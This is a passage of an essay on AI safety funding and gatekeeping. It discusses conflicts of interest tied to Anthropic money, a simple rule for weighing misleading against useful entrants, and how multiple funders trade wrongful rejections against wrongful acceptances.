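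*ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares safety organisations that depend on Anthropic money to an institute funded by the company whose drugs it tests. The drugs may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute gradually becomes less able to say that a drug doesn't work. The safety organisations would likewise find it harder to say that somebody should restrain Anthropic. Evaluators who depend on companies for access to models have a similar problem. One Anthropic employee considered irrevocably giving away all their shares, mainly so that at least one person there would be visibly free of financial bias, but eventually pledged half.

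Shared origins don't guarantee agreement, however. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the newly public company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it. Those who need Anthropic's money least may find it easiest to fall out with the company.

Admitting people based on who they know therefore lets in some commercial interests and keeps out others. An Anthropic employee with a fortune in shares may have friends at every major funder, while a professor of public health with no stake in any AI company may know no one in the field.

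### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can admit an entrant whose safety claims are misleading or reject one whose work would have helped. Suppose p is the chance that an applicant is misleading, M is the harm done by admitting a misleading one, and U is the good that a useful one would do. Admitting the applicant is worthwhile if

(1 − p)U > pM, or equivalently p < U / (U + M).

If a misleading entrant does as much harm as a useful one does good, the gatekeeper should admit any entrant that is more likely than not to be useful. If the harm is three times as large, the gatekeeper should reject any entrant with more than a 25% chance of being misleading. Nobody knows the real ratio of harm to benefit, and people who disagree about a company may be assuming different ratios.

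A misleading entrant misleads recruits and falsely reassures the public, as Vaintrob described. Donors also lose money, and honest competitors lose staff. If the company also speeds up dangerous AI, it could harm everyone. Such mistakes tend to come to light eventually, and people still bring up Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

The harm done by rejecting a useful entrant is much harder to see. The founders know they failed to get a grant, but the people their method would have protected never hear of it. If a model later causes harm that the method would have prevented, nobody is likely to trace it to a rejected application. Gatekeepers therefore have a personal reason to be too strict with strangers. Lack of time also pushes grantmakers toward strictness, because checking a stranger takes longer than phoning a friend.

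More funders would help with this, but they would also accept more misleading applicants. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30% of useful applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of misleading ones. If three funders judge independently, a useful applicant who tries all of them is rejected everywhere only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but a misleading applicant who does the same is accepted by at least one 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If all three rely on the same adviser, the rates return to 30% and 10%, so a concentrated field in this example makes fewer bad grants but loses far more good applicants.

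The example favours the concentrated field because it assumes that the adviser judges everyone equally well. In practice, advisers probably check their friends less carefully. A closed field can then make both mistakes at once, rejecting useful strangers while funding an organisation whose staff go on to found Mechanize. Bo and colleagues describe a similar pair of risks for research with human participants. Excluding it leaves the evidence on harm incomplete, but adding a few participants for show produces what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", which only looks like evidence.

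Rejection also hurts some outsiders more than others. A startup that fails to get a grant can still raise venture capital, hire from the training programmes and call its product safe. A university group or an independent researcher without the grant may have to stop. If the field excludes outsiders to keep out commercial influence, the ones who survive could be mostly companies.
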